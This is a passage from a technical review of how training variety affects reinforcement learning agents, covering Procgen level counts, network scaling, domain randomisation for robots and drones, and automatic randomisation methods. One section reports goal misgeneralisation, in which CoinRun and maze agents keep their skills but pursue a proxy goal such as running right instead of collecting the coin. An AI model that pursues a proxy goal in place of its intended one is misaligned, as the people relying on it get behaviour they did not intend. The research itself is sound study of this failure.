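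Cobbe and colleagues attribute the benefit of a large training set to an implicit curriculum. A large random set contains both easy and hard levels, and skills learned on the easy ones help with the rest. Without easy levels, an agent may never find a reward to learn from. For eight of the games, the researchers picked a single hard level on which random play almost never earns a reward. An agent trained only on that level scored zero after 200 million steps, although the same algorithm makes good progress when levels vary.

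That supports the explanation, but they chose those levels for their difficulty. A stricter test would compare training sets of different sizes whose levels are all equally hard. A narrow training run may also do badly because proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind these results, sometimes stops improving long before it has solved a task. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) kept it improving for much longer in a physics game called Kinetix by running many more copies of the environment at once. Some of the advantage of varied training might therefore disappear if the narrow agent were trained better.

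None of this contradicts the theory, because narrow training often fails to find the best possible specialist. When rewards are hard to reach and the agent can see how levels differ, variety may well raise peak performance, so a designer shouldn't assume a trade-off.

The Procgen paper also tried an extreme form of narrow training, in which every episode ran through the same levels in the same order and ended at the first failure. Agents became competent at the first several levels and rarely got past the twentieth. Randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Many older benchmarks, including the Atari games, resemble this set-up, so high scores on them can be misleading.

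### The network matters as much as the count

In Procgen, making the network two or four times wider improved scores both on unseen levels and during training on unlimited levels, while the simple three-layer network almost completely failed to learn. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) measured how the best network size changes with training compute. They trained agents of many sizes on Starpilot, one of the Procgen games, and on Craftax, a procedurally generated survival game. The best size, measured by computation per frame, grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.44, so ten times the compute calls for a network about 2.7 times as large.

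One exception to the trend was a stretch of Craftax training in which a smaller network overtook a larger one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agent did not need extra capacity because it was dropping its fighting skills in favour of finding the way into a dungeon.

Network size alone does not reliably predict performance, however. *Impoola* (2025) changed the standard Procgen network so that it averages each image feature over the whole picture before choosing an action. The largest version scored 17 per cent higher on unseen levels than the standard network, with 35 per cent fewer parameters. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that making ordinary networks deeper lowered their performance, and that the same averaging step reversed this.

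*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), a theoretical study of much simpler learners, offers a parallel to CoinRun's two networks. As the number of training tasks grew, a learner whose features were fixed in advance became more accurate on unseen tasks but less accurate on the training tasks. A learner that could form its own features mainly gained accuracy. If this carries over to agents, how much performance they lose on their training levels as the number of levels grows depends partly on whether the network can learn a representation that suits all of them.

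### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

A small generalisation gap means only that the agent can handle new levels of the same kind. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of both the training levels and the unseen ones, so an agent that simply runs to the right gets a perfect score on both.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, many more than are needed to close the generalisation gap, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. An agent that had lost its skills would get stuck or die instead.

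The researchers also checked what the agent was aiming for. PPO trains a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates rose near the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall".

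Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and a larger share reduced it further. In principle, this variation need not lower the peak score, because an agent that heads for the coin will also find it at the end of a level.

A little variation in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse in a maze game, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a small region around the corner during training. The mouse did better as the region grew, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the reward was a yellow line, and nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. When the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose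 the gem 89 per cent of the time.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding levels doesn't solve this. A level is distinguishing if the intended goal and the substitute goal require different behaviour there, and α is the share of such levels in training. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent with the substitute goal loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 1 per cent and training stops within 2 per cent of the best possible average, that agent scores well enough for training to stop. Training on a hundred times as many levels doesn't change α, so it doesn't change this result.

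The share of distinguishing levels needed in training varies between games. In maze experiments, ordinary domain randomisation needed about 1 per cent in one game and about 10 per cent in two others. Methods that select levels by regret, meaning how far the agent falls short of the best possible score, usually needed a smaller share.

A percentage of varied levels that is enough in a large training set may also be too low in a small one. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, but 2 per cent of 500 is only ten, which an agent could memorise. The feature that matters has to vary in enough levels that learning the intended goal is easier than learning the exceptions.

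### More levels or new kinds of level

Recent work on other kinds of agent supports the same conclusion. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to use tools and measured how success on held-out tests improved with different kinds of variety in the training data. They defined loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate, and fitted a power law, D^(−α), to the part of the loss that more data can remove. Here D is the number of distinct items and α is a fitted exponent.

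| What is new in each item | Exponent α | Removable loss left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Content, such as another problem in the same software project | 0.07 | 85% |
| Structure, such as different tools or feedback formats | 0.28 | 52% |
| World, such as another software project, app or website | 0.44 | 36% |

New content, the closest equivalent of another CoinRun seed, had very little effect. In one comparison, He and colleagues used 64 environments and the same amount of compute in both conditions. Replacing 64 variants of one software project with eight variants of each of eight projects raised success on unseen projects from 18.0 to 26.1 per cent.

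*DeliveryGym* (2026), in which an agent plans delivery shifts in simulated cities, makes a similar comparison at a fixed training budget. Increasing the number of task configurations within one city from 200 to 144,000 raised income by 47 per cent, while increasing the number of city maps from one to eight raised it by 61 per cent. In *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025), which trained networks to predict how an environment will respond, using 16 environments from a broad range worked about as well as using 8,000 from a narrow one. Using 8,000 from the broad range gave the best results, so the number of environments also matters once the range is wide enough. The model trained on those 8,000 also needed to observe more of a new environment before it predicted well.

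Adding training environments brings diminishing returns. In *Agent-World* (2026), a language-model agent's average score on four tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent as the number of training environments increased from zero to about 2,000, with smaller gains beyond 500. In *RLVE* (2025), performance on held-out environments also improved steadily as the number of training environments increased from 1 to 256. However, in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), a small amount of task variety helped agents learn a sequence of new task distributions, while a large amount hindered them.

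Agents differ so much in how many training levels they need that there is no standard number. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a planning agent with one that learns actions directly. The agent without planning could match the planning agent only with a new task in every episode. By contrast, *Witness* (2026) trained a model on puzzle games with fixed levels, and its gains carried over to unseen layouts with the same rules. The model could already solve some of the puzzles beforehand, which may be why it needed so little variety. *Witness* chose to vary the rules but not the layouts.

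### Choosing N from a pilot curve

If levels are free to generate, the simplest policy is to draw a new one for every episode. This gave the best score on unseen levels in all three games in the 2018 paper. If levels take money or labour to make, developers have to choose how many to use. With one method, He and colleagues spent about $4.10 to generate an environment, compared with $0.18 for a new task. A short series of pilot runs can then show when adding levels no longer improves the agent enough to justify the expense.

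1. Set aside held-out levels before training. Zheng and colleagues kept 1,024. Build a second held-out set that separates the goal from whatever usually accompanies it, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in the middle.

2. Score a policy that acts at random on both the training and the held-out levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that agents trained on 200 levels of the Procgen game Heist scored 2.9 on unseen levels, against 3.2 for random play. Without that comparison, 2.9 might look like modest success.

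3. Fix how the agent picks actions in tests. It can sample from its action probabilities or always take the most probable action. In the game Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.9 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.6 without it, and random play scored 1.2.

4. Train at widely spaced values of N, such as 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, and, if the supply allows, with a new level every episode. Use the intended network and the same number of steps throughout, and repeat each run at least three times with newly drawn levels.

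5. Plot the training and held-out scores against N on a logarithmic scale, and take the smallest N whose held-out score is close enough to the best. For CoinRun's deeper network, a tolerance of 3 points gives 4,000 levels. Doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 gained 5 points on unseen levels, the next doubling gained 1.4 and the one after that 0.5. The three-layer network gained more between 4,000 and 8,000 than in any earlier doubling, so a pilot that stops at 4,000 could mislead. Read N from the measured points and don't extrapolate the curve. Zheng and colleagues could predict the best network size at ten times the compute, but raw average scores extrapolated poorly.

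6. Continue training at the chosen N and at the next larger one. If the training scores are still rising, the limit is training time and the curve is provisional. CoinRun-Platforms agents with unlimited levels scored 16 after two billion steps and about 20 after six billion.

7. Estimate the price of robustness by subtracting the held-out score at the chosen N from the training score at the smallest N. If it is large, try a better network or a longer run before cutting the number of levels.

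8. Look at the second held-out set. If the agent does well on ordinary unseen levels and badly on these, raise the share of training levels in which the goal and its usual companion come apart, and repeat the pilot. If both held-out scores level off too low, spend the remaining budget on levels of a new kind.

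## Choosing what to vary and how widely: evidence from robots

For physical parameters such as mass, friction and motor strength, a robot designer has to decide how far the simulated values should stray from the nominal ones. A sensible procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the properties of the real robot that affect the task, and set the simulator to match.
2. Randomise what remains uncertain, over values that the robot could plausibly have.
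3. Check the ranges against data from the real robot before a new policy controls it.
4. Train policies at several widths and compare them on the real robot.

In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) recommends measuring before randomising whenever a task needs speed or precision, because very wide ranges can make a policy too cautious even on the nominal robot.

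### Measuring the robot

Motors are a major source of error in simulated robots. An electric motor can produce less torque the faster it turns, so a policy trained in a simulator that allows full torque at every speed learns motions that the real robot cannot perform. Timing errors are easy to miss. Lee points out that many simulators pause while the policy computes its next action, but a real robot keeps moving. Designers should therefore measure the delay between sensing and acting and build it into the simulation.

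Researchers can measure a motor without special equipment. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, recorded how a joint moved in response to commands and then adjusted a simulated motor until it moved the same way. On a recording they had not used for fitting, a motor model with only three fitted parameters was wrong by 8.7 thousandths of a radian on average, compared with 14.2 for a model fitted to data from a motor test stand. The test-stand data covered only steady speeds, so it is probably best to measure a motor while it speeds up and slows down as it will in the task.

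The same researchers then fitted the simulator's motor parameters to a small walking robot and trained two policies without domain randomisation, one with the fitted values and one with the simulator's defaults. Over ten seven-second runs on the real robot, the policy trained with fitted values walked 1.64 metres on average and turned 27 degrees off course, while the other walked 1.12 metres and turned 109 degrees. Measuring the motors clearly helped, although untuned defaults are a weak baseline and Kovalev and colleagues did not train a randomised policy for comparison. It probably left a good part of the sim-to-real gap in place, since even the better policy fell well short of the 2.8 metres that a steady walk at the commanded speed would have covered.

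### Turning measurements into ranges

Repeated measurements of the same part give a natural starting range. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) reports measured motor friction of 0.2 newton-metres in the hips of a four-legged robot and 0.5 in the knees. Training used friction of 0 to 0.3 in the hips and 0.1 to 0.7 in the knees, to allow for differences between motors. A policy trained without varied physics made the real robot shake.

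A range can also come from manufacturing tolerances. The 270-gram quadruped in *Around the World* (2026) has replaceable printed feet whose contact diameter varies from about 12 to 16 millimetres, depending on printing and wear. Its simulator gives each copy of the robot one of four foot shapes and shifts the point of contact by up to 2 millimetres.

A range can be asymmetric. The humanoid in *SSR* (2026) trains with a trunk from 2 kilograms lighter to 12.5 kilograms heavier than nominal, presumably because a robot is more likely to pick up a load than to become lighter. Its limb masses vary by only 10 per cent and its motor strength by 20 per cent.

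Sometimes designers discover a missing parameter only when the real robot moves poorly. During the first hardware tests in *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid's ankles moved too stiffly, so the researchers added random bumps to the simulated ground. On a second humanoid, the ankle mechanism tended to stick, and they randomised joint friction for that robot.

A more systematic method is to leave out one group of parameters at a time and test the resulting policies on the real robot. OpenAI did this for the block-turning hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*. The team first calibrated its simulator and centred many of the ranges on the calibrated values. It then varied masses from half to one and a half times those values, friction by 30 per cent either way and the size of the block by 5 per cent. It also added crude versions of effects the simulator lacked, including slack in the joints,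 delayed actions and small random forces on the block.

Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. A trial's score is the number of requested positions the policy reached in a row, up to 50, before it dropped the block or ran out of time.

| Randomisation in training | Median score | Worst and best trials |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| Everything except observation noise | 8.5 | 1 and 45 |
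| Everything except physics | 2 | 1 and 7 |
| Everything except the added effects | 2 | 0 and 16 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 and 6 |

Leaving out either the varied physics or the added effects was almost as bad as leaving out everything. The result for observation noise is less clear, because trials of the same policy varied too much for ten of them to distinguish medians of 8.5 and 13. Those trials tracked the block with a motion-capture system that had very little noise. When a camera-based system was used instead, leaving out observation noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5, so whether a parameter is worth varying can depend on the robot's sensors.

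This robustness took a lot of training by the standards of 2018: about 100 simulated years, compared with 3 without randomisation. Most of the extra training went into coping with varied physics, which was also one of the groups of randomisations the hand needed most. The team had designed the ranges for a block, and with a sphere the hand managed only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because training hadn't varied how objects roll.

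### How a wrong range shows in behaviour

A range centred on the wrong value can produce a policy that walks well in the simulator and badly on the robot. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, describe three such failures in a four-legged robot:

- If the masses in training are higher than the real one, the robot holds its body too high and can tip over.
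- If they are lower, it crouches, which strains the joints and makes the feet more likely to hit things.
- If the friction in training is too high, it relies on grip that the real floor doesn't provide, and slips.

Scores from the simulator can't reveal these mistakes, since the simulator contains the same wrong values. But the real robot's behaviour helps designers find them. If the robot crouches, for example, they should check whether it weighs more than its simulated copies.

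Danesh and colleagues also devised a way to check whether the training range covers the real robot without running the new policy on it. They train several critics (reward-predicting networks) to agree about environments inside the current range and disagree about those just outside it. They then feed the critics recordings of the real robot walking under an existing safe policy. If the critics disagree more than they normally do about familiar simulated runs, the real robot probably lies outside the range, so the researchers widen the range and continue training.

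For the four-legged robot, ten recordings were enough. Varying the mass added to the body by 1 kilogram either way failed the check, while 3 kilograms passed and the simulator's default was 5. With the 3-kilogram range, the robot completed every 60-second walking trial on concrete, carpet and a smooth resin floor while carrying a 3-kilogram load. However, the method widens only one parameter at a time and depends on recordings that represent the conditions the robot will meet. It also stops at the first range that passes, so finding out whether a slightly wider one would work better requires comparing several widths.

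### Comparing widths on racing drones

Ferede and colleagues made this comparison with two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. They trained four specialist policies for each drone, randomly varying each of its estimated parameters by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent respectively. They trained a ninth policy to fly both drones, using parameter ranges wide enough to include both drones' values. The table gives the average reward from 1,000 simulated flights with the estimated parameters and from three real flights. Simulated crash rates are in brackets.

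| Policy | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, 0% | 78.6 (0.6%) | 8.1 | 99.4 (2.0%) | 13.0 |
| Specialist, 10% | 77.6 (0.3%) | 59.7 | 92.8 (1.5%) | 72.2 |
| Specialist, 20% | 69.0 (0.0%) | 55.6 | 88.3 (0.3%) | 71.3 |
| Specialist, 30% | 60.0 (0.0%) | 53.6 | 74.0 (0.1%) | 62.9 |
| Two-drone policy | 64.7 (5.4%) | 49.3 | 76.8 (1.2%) | 61.1 |

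In simulation, training for robustness clearly reduced performance, and wider ranges reduced it more. Randomising by 10 per cent lowered the reward by only 1 per cent on the 3-inch drone and 7 per cent on the 5-inch one, but randomising by 30 per cent lowered it by about a quarter on both, from 99.35 to 74.03 on the 5-inch drone. The 5-inch drone's crash rate fell over the same span from 2.0 to 0.1 per cent, even though only the starting position varied in these tests, so the narrowly trained policy was evidently flying closer to the limit.

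On the real drones, the specialists trained without randomisation had by far the lowest rewards, and those trained with 10 per cent randomisation had the highest. Randomising more than that only made the drones slower or less accurate.

The sim-to-real gap would have been a misleading guide to the best randomisation width. On the 3-inch drone, the difference between simulated and real reward shrank from about 18 points at 10 per cent randomisation to 6 at 30 per cent, but this was because the simulated reward fell faster than the real one.

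The samples are small, with each policy making only three twelve-second flights on each drone it was meant for, all on one battery that was nearly empty by the third. Repeated flights by a randomised policy differed by about a point or less, but they all used the same trained network, and a second training run might have produced a different one. The failure at 0 per cent is far too large for such variation to be a likely explanation. But the 10 and 20 per cent policies differed by less than a point on the 5-inch drone, and the 20 per cent policy flew through more gates, 48 or 49 against 46 or 47. The researchers tried no width between 0 and 10 per cent, so the best width could be below 10 per cent.

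The specialists also flew more slowly than the theoretical optimum. Ferede and colleagues calculated an optimal lap of 1.07 seconds for the 5-inch drone, ignoring air resistance, while their fastest policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in reality. They attribute most of the difference to the policies keeping well away from the edges of the gates. The speed lost to robustness was therefore measured against specialists that were not optimal themselves.

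### Why the two-drone policy beat some specialists

In simulation, the two-drone policy earned more reward than the 30 per cent specialist on both drones, although it had to cover two very different machines. The width of the training distributions can't explain this alone, and a likely reason is that the distributions also differed in shape.

The specialists' parameters all varied independently, including those of the four rotors. On the 5-inch drone, the values for how strongly each rotor tips the drone forwards or backwards lie between 548 and 640. With 30 per cent randomisation, one rotor could have a value of 384 and another 832, so the specialist trained on many lopsided drones. In the two-drone scheme, all four rotors shared a base value between 200 and 800, and each differed from it by at most 50, so the drones varied widely in strength but each was nearly balanced.

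A drone whose rotors differ in strength keeps turning when its policy commands straight flight, and a policy that receives only the current state can't predict which way it will turn. A policy may well need to be more cautious to handle this than to handle drones whose rotors are all equally strong or weak. This explanation is an inference from the published ranges, and testing it would require training specialist policies on drones whose rotors vary together.

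The shared base value also meant that the policy never trained on the 3-inch drone as measured. That drone's four values for sideways tilting run from 479 to 650, a spread of 171, but the two-drone scheme never allows a spread above 100, so no draw could produce all four together, even though each lies within its range. This may help to explain why the policy crashed in 5.4 per cent of simulated flights with the 3-inch drone, compared with 1.2 per cent with the 5-inch drone. Before training, designers should check that a single random draw can produce all the measured robot's parameters together.

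On the real drones, the two-drone policy earned slightly less than the 30 per cent specialists. However, every specialist crashed in at least 99.8 per cent of simulated flights on the other drone. The two-drone policy's rewards of 49 and 61 are good for someone who needs one policy to fly both drones, but someone who owns only one drone would give up 10 or 11 points compared with the best specialist.

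### An intermediate range for a humanoid

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (March 2026) also found that a moderate amount of variation worked best. They trained walking policies for a humanoid robot 180 centimetres tall and weighing 100 kilograms, and compared three sets of parameter ranges, widening most of the ranges together.

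| Ranges | Mass and friction | Longest control delay | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | ±40% | 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | ±60% | 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The errors were measured in simulation, not on the real humanoid. The reference figure comes from a test by Cha and colleagues in which the robot had to walk at 0.8 metres per second with its parameters at their nominal values. They trained the policies in Isaac Gym and ran this test in a different simulator, MuJoCo.

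The change of simulator probably explains why the narrow ranges did worst even at nominal values. Two simulators compute contacts and joint forces differently, so a policy can encounter unfamiliar physics even when every listed parameter is the same. The test therefore resembles a mild version of moving to a real robot, and it does not isolate the performance lost by training for robustness. Cha and colleagues attribute the loss from excessively wide ranges to over-cautious behaviour.

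The figures are better evidence for the ranking than for the exact sizes of the errors. In another nominal test from the same paper, the policy with ordinary randomisation averaged 0.42 metres per second when given the same command, a shortfall too large to be consistent with an error of 0.201. Sideways and turning movements hardly changed with the ranges. Since most of the parameters widened together, it isn't possible to tell from the comparison which caused the improvement or the loss.

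The best width here was 40 per cent for mass and friction, while the drones did best at 10 per cent for almost everything, so a percentage that works on one robot is a poor default for another. The right width depends on how wrong the simulator could be about each parameter and how badly the robot would fail as a result.

### Spending time on measurement or on breadth

Measurement takes time on the real robot, which is usually scarce, whereas widening a range takes only computing. Rizvi and Tomar compared the two on their simulated pendulum by varying the number of measurement runs and the width of the range around the resulting estimate. In each run they applied random torques to the "real" pendulum and recorded noisy speeds. They then chose the mass and length that best predicted those speeds. The true mass was 2.0 and the true length was 1.5, and an engineer without measurements would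 have assumed 1.0 for both.

Without measurements, a policy trained on the assumed values scored −771. Five runs raised the score to about −420, ten raised it to −344 and fifty to −337, so the first few runs produced nearly all of the improvement. The estimated values were still well off after fifty runs. Rizvi and Tomar attribute this to sensor noise, which biased the fit, and to the limited grid of values they searched.

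When any measurements were available, not varying the parameters worked best. Varying them by 20 per cent around the estimate lowered the score by 18 to 35 points, and varying them by 50 per cent lowered it by 165 to 198. Without measurements, the width of the range made no reliable difference in the main experiment. A wide range helped when the true pendulum was even further from the assumed one, because only a wide range came near the true values.

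This partly agrees with the linear theory, in which the best range also shrinks as data accumulate. But in the theory randomisation clearly helps when data are scarce, whereas in the pendulum experiment it did not help even after only five runs. One possible reason is that a pendulum that misses its target can swing again, while an unstable system or a walking robot may never recover from the same error.

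Several features of the experiment favour measurement. The simulator uses the same equations as the "real" pendulum, only two numbers are unknown, and random torques, which could damage a robot, are harmless in simulation. Wide ranges also include pendulums that the motor can barely move, and may have needed longer training. The number of runs needed to bring the estimate about as close as it would get depended on sensor noise, ranging from five with half the noise to nearly fifty with twice the noise. Rizvi and Tomar therefore limit their advice to parameters that measurement can identify.

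### When the simulator has the wrong structure

The best argument for randomising widely is that measurement cannot correct for effects that a simulator's equations leave out, such as slack in joints, belts that stretch and floors that give way. The pendulum experiment had no such effects, but on most robots they are a large part of what the simulator gets wrong.

Ferede and colleagues had measured the parameters of both drones, but the policies trained only on the measured values failed, whereas in the pendulum experiment such policies did best. One plausible reason is that varying a known parameter can partly reproduce an effect the simulator omits. For example, the drone simulator has no battery, but a drone whose rotors reach a lower top speed flies somewhat like one whose battery is running down.

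Cha and colleagues show why such stand-ins have limits. Let s be the state of the robot and x its environment parameters. Changing x has the same effect on the robot's motion as leaving x at its nominal value and adding a torque f(s, x) to the joints. (For a robot that moves about freely, f also includes forces on its body.) The simulator's equations fix the form of f, so randomising x can only produce torques of that form. If a real joint acts like a spring and the simulated joint does not, no range for x, however wide, will produce the right torque.

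Cha and colleagues tested this by adding springs to the simulated joints after training. Of three policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation, two fell and the third made no forward progress. On the real humanoid, all the policies trained this way fell on a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. These policies were trained with the reference ranges, so the tests don't rule out that policies trained with the wide ranges would have done somewhat better.

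Their alternative replaces f with a small neural network that takes in the robot's state and outputs an extra torque of up to 50 newton-metres at each joint. The network's weights are random, not learned, and change at the start of each episode, so the pattern of disturbance is new and arbitrary each time. Half of the simulated robots receive no disturbance, which lets the policy learn a normal walk as well.

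Policies trained like this averaged 0.36 metres per second with the springs, slightly under half the commanded speed, and crossed the mat in every training run. Widening the randomisation in the right way also did little or no harm to performance under nominal conditions. The policies' forward-speed error in MuJoCo was 0.134 metres per second, compared with 0.201 for ordinary randomisation, and only their turning was slightly less accurate. No narrowly trained policy was tested, so it is unknown how much nominal performance these policies lost relative to narrow training.

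Designers thus need to know whether their remaining error comes from the parameter values or the equations. A comparison by Kovalev and colleagues suggests a way to find out. They fitted a three-parameter motor model, then separately calculated whatever torque best reproduced the recorded motion at each moment. The average error was 8.7 thousandths of a radian with the model and 2.9 with the calculated torques. Some of that improvement may come from fitting noise in the recording, but the rest is error that no values of the three parameters could remove.

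If a fitted simulator comes close to this lower limit on motions like those in the task, narrow ranges around the measured values are a reasonable start. If it stays far above the limit, the next step is to add the missing effect to the simulator, as OpenAI did with slack and delays, or to train with random torques if that effect is unknown.

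## Widening the variation gradually and giving the agent memory

A policy trained on wide, fixed ranges encounters extreme environments from its first episode, before it has learned the task. It also has to act without first identifying which environment it is in. Both problems can lower its score. Designers can make training easier by starting with one environment and widening the ranges only as the policy improves. They can also give the policy a memory, so that it can identify its environment from recent experience and then act more like a specialist, as the car did after a safe first lap.

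### Automatic domain randomisation

OpenAI's block-turning hand had needed months of manual adjustment to its ranges. For a harder task, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced this work with automatic domain randomisation (ADR), an algorithm that widens a parameter's range when the policy does well enough at the edge of it. A success is again one requested movement of the object, with at most 50 per episode. The algorithm works as follows:

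1. Set the lower and upper boundary of every parameter to the value calibrated on the real robot, so that training starts in a single environment.
2. In about half of the episodes, draw all the parameters from their current ranges and train as usual.
3. In the other half, pick one parameter at random and fix it at its lower or upper boundary. Draw the rest as usual, train on the episode, and record the number of successes under that boundary.
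4. When a boundary has 240 results, average them and clear the record. If the average is at least 20 successes, move the boundary outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or fewer, move it inwards by 0.02. Otherwise leave it where it is.

The 0.02 step is in scaled units, which differ for each parameter. For the size of the cube, one step is a change of about 0.3 per cent. Moving a single boundary by one whole unit takes at least 50 steps, and so at least 12,000 episodes at that boundary.

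The ranges keep growing until the policy no longer performs well enough, which may be long after they cover everything the real robot could encounter. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although real gravity hardly varies. The cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and its mass from 36 to 158 grams. Randomising this widely goes against the advice to randomise only what is uncertain, and it relies on the policy's ability to adapt to each simulated environment.

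Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall width of the ranges by their entropy. With d parameters, each drawn uniformly between a lower boundary l and an upper boundary u, the entropy is

H = (1/d) × the sum of log(u − l) over all parameters.

Entropy is measured in nats per dimension, using the natural logarithm. If the entropy is H, the geometric mean of the range widths is e^H, so an entropy of 0 corresponds to a geometric mean of 1. Entropy doesn't indicate which parameters vary, since doubling one range and halving another leaves it unchanged.

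### What the wider ranges achieved

The team tested ADR on the earlier project's block-turning task, with ten trials per policy on the real hand. The simulated scores below come from 500 trials using that project's manually set randomisation ranges.

| Training ranges | Entropy | Mean successes, simulated | Mean successes, real | Median, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
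| ADR, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The XXL policy's typical range was about 3.6 times as wide as the small policy's. But the small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one run after about 0.6, 4 and 14 days. The XL and XXL policies trained for longer and on more hardware, so some of the improvement down the table must come from extra training. The best comparison is between the large ADR policy and the policy with hand-set ranges, which had the same network, settings and training time. They did about equally well in simulation, but the ADR policy averaged five times as many successes on the real hand.

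The manually chosen ranges had worked well a year earlier. When the team ran its 2018 policy on the robot hand again, the policy's average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0, presumably because both the hardware and the simulation had changed. Ranges tuned to one version of a robot can evidently go out of date quickly.

Akkaya and colleagues didn't score any of these policies in the calibrated environment alone, so we don't know how much peak performance, if any, was lost in making them robust. The closest evidence is in the simulated column. With equal training, the large ADR policy scored 2 points lower on the hand-set ranges than the policy trained on those ranges. The XXL policy, with much more training, scored 4 points higher. This is consistent with the small initial loss coming from too little training rather than from a compromise between environments, although the hand-set policy might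 also have improved with more training.

Starting narrow seems to matter. The team took the ranges that ADR had reached at four stages, kept them fixed, and trained new policies on them from scratch. All learned more slowly than a policy trained with ADR, and those trained on the widest ranges learned the slowest.

Good calibration also remained useful. On a simplified Rubik's cube, a policy trained in an improved simulation of the hand averaged 14.3 successes over ten real trials, against 4.8 for one trained in the old simulation. To cover effects missing from the simulator, the team disturbed the hand's actions with untrained random networks and let ADR set the strength of the disturbance. Cha and colleagues later used a similar method to disturb torques.

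### The Rubik's cube

A standard program worked out the moves to solve the cube, and the policy only had to carry them out with one hand. The test sequence had 43 moves, counting both face turns and flips of the whole cube. With a cube that measured its own face angles, the best ADR policy averaged 26.8 moves over ten trials, completing at least half of the sequence in six trials and all of it in two. When cameras had to measure the face angles as well, the average fell to 12.8 and no trial reached the end. A policy trained with ADR for only two weeks averaged just 3.8 moves, compared with 1.8 for one trained for the same time on hand-set ranges.

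The best policies took several months and roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, compared with about 100 years for the block in 2018. That total covers the whole project, including changes to the simulation, the network and ADR itself, so it doesn't show how much experience ADR adds to a training run.

*EigenDEXplore* (Gupta, Lum and colleagues, 2026) used ADR to train a four-fingered hand to turn a cube, and compared ways of choosing the random finger movements that a policy tries in training. Its method, which favours the coordinated movements of human hands, averaged 12.3 successes against 8.8 for independent joint movements, with both tested at the same level of randomisation. It also got through the early widening sooner. The gain came from better exploration, which shows that ADR can widen the ranges earlier when other parts of the training method help the policy learn.

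### Widening as far as a success rate allows

ADR spends half its episodes at boundaries and learns about one boundary at a time. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, propose a method called DORAEMON that adjusts all the parameters at once, using only the episodes that training produces anyway. It looks for the training distribution D with the highest entropy, subject to

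G(p, D) ≥ α,

where G is the probability that policy p succeeds in an environment drawn from D, and α is a success rate that the designer chooses. Each parameter has a beta distribution, which can start as a narrow peak and flatten until every value in a fixed interval is equally likely.

After each batch of K episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy. DORAEMON then estimates how often the policy would succeed under a candidate distribution D′:

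estimated G = (1/K) × the sum, over the successful episodes, of D′(x)/D(x).

If the candidate makes heavy boxes twice as likely, for example, each success with a heavy box counts double. Among the candidates whose estimate is at least α, the method picks the one with the highest entropy. It considers only candidates close to the current distribution, because the estimate becomes unreliable further away. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. If the success rate has already dropped below α, the method first moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success, usually by narrowing the ranges again.

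A toy problem from the same paper shows why α matters. A cart on a frictionless slope has to hold its position near the middle by pushing against gravity. The slope can be anything up to vertical, but the cart's push is limited, so it can only succeed if

sin(slope) ≤ maximum push / weight.

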